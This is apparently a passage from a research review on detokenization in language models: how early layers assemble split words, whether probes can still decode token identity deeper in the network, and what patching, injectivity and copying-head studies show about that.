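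A related weakness of canonicity is that it would count a split word as a partial failure if its vector were unlike the intact word's, even if that vector still supported sensible predictions.

Readouts have no such restriction, and they suggest that models do assemble words that are always split. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the Patchscopes method to words in fourteen languages, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that the model often forms part of a word before the whole. For example, the model receives "Layla" as `L`, `ay` and `la`. Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth.

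This resembles the relays in Llama 2, where middle pieces pass on information about the first piece. It doesn't show that the relays carry assembled fragments such as "Lay", because Mehta and colleagues did not test whether the last piece depends on them. The readout can also lag behind the information, so the model has the name by the fifth layer but may have assembled it earlier.

Patching could be extended to these words without canonicity. One could take two names that share a last piece, copy the layer 1 attention output from one to the other, and use Patchscopes to see which name the model repeats.

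Llama 2 may also be a poor guide to other models. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately and added their vectors. They then checked whether the sum, after a rotation fitted on other words, was closest to the vector of the right whole word.

This worked well through most of the network in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked only moderately at the embeddings and hardly at all after that. When Peng and colleagues instead ran both pieces together, so that attention could connect them, the Llama models did well in their middle layers. Their test doesn't show how or when a model joins the pieces, but it gives some reason to expect the process to differ between model families, even those that share rotary position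 embeddings.

### Assembly depth and deletion damage

Lad and colleagues deleted layers in four of the twelve models: GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B. The twelve do not include GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Medium, and Lad and colleagues did not test Llama 2 7B.

The fragile region extends no deeper in GPT-2 than in Pythia, even though GPT-2 XL takes more layers than Pythia 6.9B to assemble split words. Deleting layer 0 is catastrophic in both families, and both tolerate the loss of single layers soon after it. After layer 1, Pythia 6.9B has most of the information needed to assemble a two-piece word, while GPT-2 XL has almost none. GPT-2 XL continues assembling two-piece words up to about layer 7 and four-piece words up to about layer 17, across layers that can be deleted one at a time with little damage. If the first layers were fragile because they assemble words, the fragile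 region should extend deeper in GPT-2.

Deleting a layer that assembles split words does little damage in Pythia too. In Pythia 6.9B, copying the stream closes 80% of the gap by layer 3, yet Belrose and colleagues found that deleting layer 1, 2 or 3 barely affected the model's perplexity. So deletion damage doesn't peak where words are assembled in either model family.

These layers may still matter for split words, since other layers can compensate when one is deleted and averages can hide damage at a few positions. Zeroing the layer 1 MLP's output in Llama 2 did noticeable but limited harm at the last pieces of words. Measuring canonicity in GPT-2 XL after deleting each early layer in turn would show whether the same is true there.

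Patching has the opposite problem in layer 0, where it can miss a component that the model needs. Copying an output from one run to another reveals only the effect of what differs between them. In Llama 2, the layer 0 MLP at `or` produces nearly the same output whether the word is "poor" or "error", so copying it changes nothing. But setting that output to zero lowers canonicity about as much as zeroing the MLP output in layer 1. Layer 0 seems to prepare the last piece for joining before information about the earlier piece arrives, which fits the suggestion that layer 0 acts as an extension of the embedding.

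The first layer's attention is harder to explain. Removing it alone severely damaged Llama 2 7B in Kim and colleagues' tests. But Busigin and Pinter found no sign that this attention gives the token `or` information about whether it follows `_po` or `_err`. Likewise, Kaplan and colleagues measured extra attention from the second piece of a split word to the first in layers 1 and 2 but not in layer 0. So most of the damage in Kim and colleagues' tests probably came from losing something other than the joining of word pieces.

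## How long token identity survives in the network

Once the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word, the model may no longer need that token's identity. Feucht and colleagues found that probes for token identity fail early in the network at these positions. This "token erasure" is the most direct evidence that early layers use a token's identity and then discard it. But it shows only that probes can no longer decode the identity, which may still be present and used by later layers.

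### Erasure at the last token

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used the vector at a given position to predict the current token, one of the three tokens before it, or the next token. They trained the probes on a sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

The first test of the probes used names in short factual prompts that the model completes correctly (5,063 for Llama 2). At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell rapidly in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. In "Star Wars", for example, the effect appears at `_Wars` but not at `_Star`. The probes showed the same pattern at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and Llama 3 gave similar results.

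The evidence from names is cleaner than the evidence from words. Feucht and colleagues identified words by splitting the text at spaces, so "together" followed by a comma would count as a multi-token word that ends in a comma. Some of the effect they measured for words may therefore be due to punctuation.

At names that consist of a single token, the probes could identify the *preceding* token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at ordinary tokens. A model has to recall facts about these names too, so the loss of information about neighbouring tokens seems to accompany the joining of several tokens rather than result from recalling facts.

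On ordinary text from the Pile, averaged over all positions, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the network. Some decline is expected at every position, because each starts with the current token and must end with a prediction of the next one. In an example from *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026), the vectors mostly decode to the current token in layers 0–6 and to the next token in layers 21–26. Accuracy drops much earlier at the ends of words and names than the average suggests, so there is no single layer at which identity becomes unreadable for every kind of token.

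### Recovering a vocabulary from erasure

If erasure marks where a model joins tokens, erasure alone should be enough to find the joined units. Feucht and colleagues designed an *erasure score* to find them this way. It compares the probabilities that the probes assign to the correct tokens at layer 1 and at layer 9.

For each token in a sequence, the score uses the drop in probability for the tokens one and two places back. A drop raises the score if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and lowers it if the earlier token lies outside. The last token's loss of its own identity also raises the score. Dividing by the number of terms makes sequences of different lengths comparable. In "Calgary", split into `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`, the sequence `g`, `ary` would score lower if the probability for `_Cal` had also dropped at `g`, because `_Cal` lies outside that sequence.

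The researchers divided 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama 2, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The sequences included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names.

Llama 3's larger vocabulary may explain part of this difference. The model has fewer split words to join, so it may form longer units. Its sequences included "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But the top sequence in one article was "After the Games she commented" with punctuation at both ends, which does not seem to be a unit of meaning.

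The score also mixes a loss of token identity inside the word with a gain in information about the tokens before it. For a two-token sequence, it has five terms, and only two of them concern tokens inside the sequence, so completely erasing both tokens would give a score of 2/5, or 0.4. But "storm", split into two tokens, scored 0.716 for Llama 2. The rest must come from tokens before the word, which the probes recover better at layer 9 than at layer 1.

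The score is also weak evidence about depth, because replacing layer 9 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 left the share of multi-token words among the recovered sequences at 31–33%.

### When a probe fails but the information remains

A linear probe adds up the entries of a vector with fixed weights, so it can fail when the meaning of one entry depends on another. Suppose the first entry is 1 for token A and −1 for token B at most positions, with the signs reversed at the ends of words. The second entry is 1 at most positions and −1 at the ends of words. The product of the two entries is always 1 for A and −1 for B, but no linear probe can identify the token at every position. A probe trained mostly on other positions would work at those positions and fail at the ends of words, which is the pattern Feucht and colleagues found.

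They did check for a simpler problem, that the probes had seen too few of the tokens that occur in names. Sequences from names and from other text were about equally common in the training sample. This doesn't rule out a change of format at the last token. A separate probe trained only on the last tokens of split words would test that better.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The partial recovery is a clear sign that probes can miss information.

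The middle layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 must have kept at least some of the token identity that the probes missed there, because the probes' accuracy recovered in later layers. A token's identity enters the network only at its own position, and attention can't fetch it from earlier positions, so if the middle layers had removed it, later layers could only have guessed it from the context. These results average over many kinds of token, however, so they don't show that the middle layers also keep token identity at the ends of split words.

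More flexible probes can help, but their success can be misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether readouts could find a task's answer inside a model that researchers could steer towards that answer. The logit lens succeeded in 61 of 72 combinations of model and task, the tuned lens in one more, and a small nonlinear probe in another five. The probe also appeared to succeed on a task about the colours of objects, but it did at least as well on a control version, so that result was not evidence that the answer was there.

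*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) included such a control for whole words. It trained probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the vector at the word's last token. In English, the accuracy of linear probes started at 80–100% and declined with depth, though less in the larger models that predict the next token. The control gave each word form a random label, and the probes learned these labels about as well.

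Li and Subramani conclude that the probes relied on surface correlations instead of finding a representation of the base form. The control is also evidence about token identity, because a probe can learn arbitrary labels for words and apply them in new sentences only if the vectors still distinguish the words. A word may remain identifiable this way after its separate pieces can no longer be decoded.

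### Present at every depth

Strictly speaking, models almost never erase a token at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same vector. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final vector at the last position for prompt $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. For two different prompts, consider the squared distance

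$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The proof relies on the model's components being *analytic* functions, which are extremely smooth. This means $h$ is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set that a random choice has probability zero of landing in. To rule out the first possibility, it is enough to find one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token, a model that passes the embeddings through unchanged does this. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first token that differs. Random starting parameters therefore give different prompts different vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that ordinary training preserves this.

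The result also holds at every layer inside the network. Given the preceding tokens, the vector at a position determines the current token. The vector at `astern` therefore still determines the token after the probes fail to identify it.

Nikolaou and colleagues used this to recover text with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. Most of their failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

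But this kind of presence doesn't show where a model stops using a token. The appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to the model's output probabilities. If even the output determines the whole prompt, the same property can't identify an earlier layer as the place where the model stops using a token.

The recovery algorithms can also use the vectors at every position and run the model again for each candidate token, whereas a layer has fixed weights and one pass to extract what it needs. Differences large enough for a search to detect may therefore be too small or too tangled for a layer to use.

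Trained decoders better approximate what a layer can extract from the vectors it receives. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained models to reconstruct the input tokens from the vectors at different layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, and they recovered fewer tokens from deeper layers. The paper's explanation is that each layer can only reduce the information about the input. Given the injectivity result, a better explanation is that the information stays but becomes harder to extract.

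### Tokens that later layers copy

Decodability is also a poor guide to whether the network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the early layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could hardly read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching there no longer changed the answer.

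For language models, the best causal evidence comes from copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) gave four models a random sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence. They then patched each attention head's output from this run into a run in which the first sequence was different. If the correct next token from the original run became more likely, the head must have carried information about that token's identity.

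The heads that copied single tokens were scattered through the network and more likely to be in late layers. In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, one of the four strongest was in layer 21. Such heads tend to attend to the earlier occurrence of the token they are about to copy, so the token's identity must still be available at that position in the head's layer. A different set of heads, concentrated somewhat before the middle of the network, copied whole words and names and attended to the last token of the word.

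Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense after its token-copying heads were removed, but it could still translate words. Removing the word-copying heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

Removing 32 token-copying heads made Llama 2 paraphrase ordinary sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". The remaining heads evidently preserved much of the meaning, but the model needed the token-copying heads to reproduce the exact wording.

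The results with random tokens are good evidence that models need token identity well after the first layers. They don't contradict erasure, because random tokens form no words, so the early layers have nothing to join. The results with paraphrases come closer to contradicting it, but they don't show whether later layers use the identity of a split word's *last* piece.

### Letters from the middle layers

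To spell a word, a model also needs more than the word's meaning. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had four models spell single tokens letter by letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them correctly. The researchers trained nonlinear probes to predict each letter from the vector at the position just before it.

In Llama 3, the accuracy of these probes jumped near the 14th of its 32 layers, about 45% of the way through the network. In three of the four models, attention back to the original token peaked at the layer where accuracy jumped. This suggests that the models retrieve spelling information from the token's position around that depth, although nobody tested whether removing this attention would prevent the retrieval.

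Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the letter information present at a word's own tokens from what the model adds when asked about spelling. In 16 models, linear probes could read some properties of a word's letters from these tokens. For the last letter, 73% of the signal was already in the embedding. Asking about the word produced a further signal at the answer position, and in the second half of the network this signal was stronger in larger models. The paper leaves open whether the late layers compute the answer, combine information from several tokens or only change the format of the information.

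Information about a word's spelling can also outlast the identity of its tokens. *SubTokenTest* (2026) probed the last token of a word in Qwen2.5 7B for how many times each letter occurs in the whole word. Accuracy rose sharply in the first two or three layers and, for normal words, stayed fairly stable in the deeper ones. The last token evidently receives information about the letters in earlier tokens, but a model could keep this as a property of the whole word without tracking how the tokenizer split it. Finding spelling information in late layers is therefore weaker evidence that token identity survives than verbatim copying is.

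### Three answers about depth

The table sorts the findings by the three senses in which a layer might consume a token.

| Question | Kind of token | What happens with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Does a component read the identity? | Any token | Attention in layer 0 does |
| | Random tokens in a copying task | Some heads in late layers still do |
| Can a probe decode it? | Last token of a split word or name | Accuracy falls quickly in the early layers |
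| | Tokens in general | Accuracy falls gradually, or falls and partly recovers |
| Do later layers need it? | Tokens in nonsense text | Yes, for copying |
| | Last token of a split word | No direct test |

The most important question for detokenization is whether later layers still need the identity of a split word's last token. One test is to have a model copy names that start with the same tokens but end with different ones, so that the start doesn't reveal the ending. If the model relies on the whole name at the last token, removing the token-copying heads should do little harm there. If removing them does as much harm as it does when the model copies nonsense, later layers must still be using the token identity that the probes failed to find.
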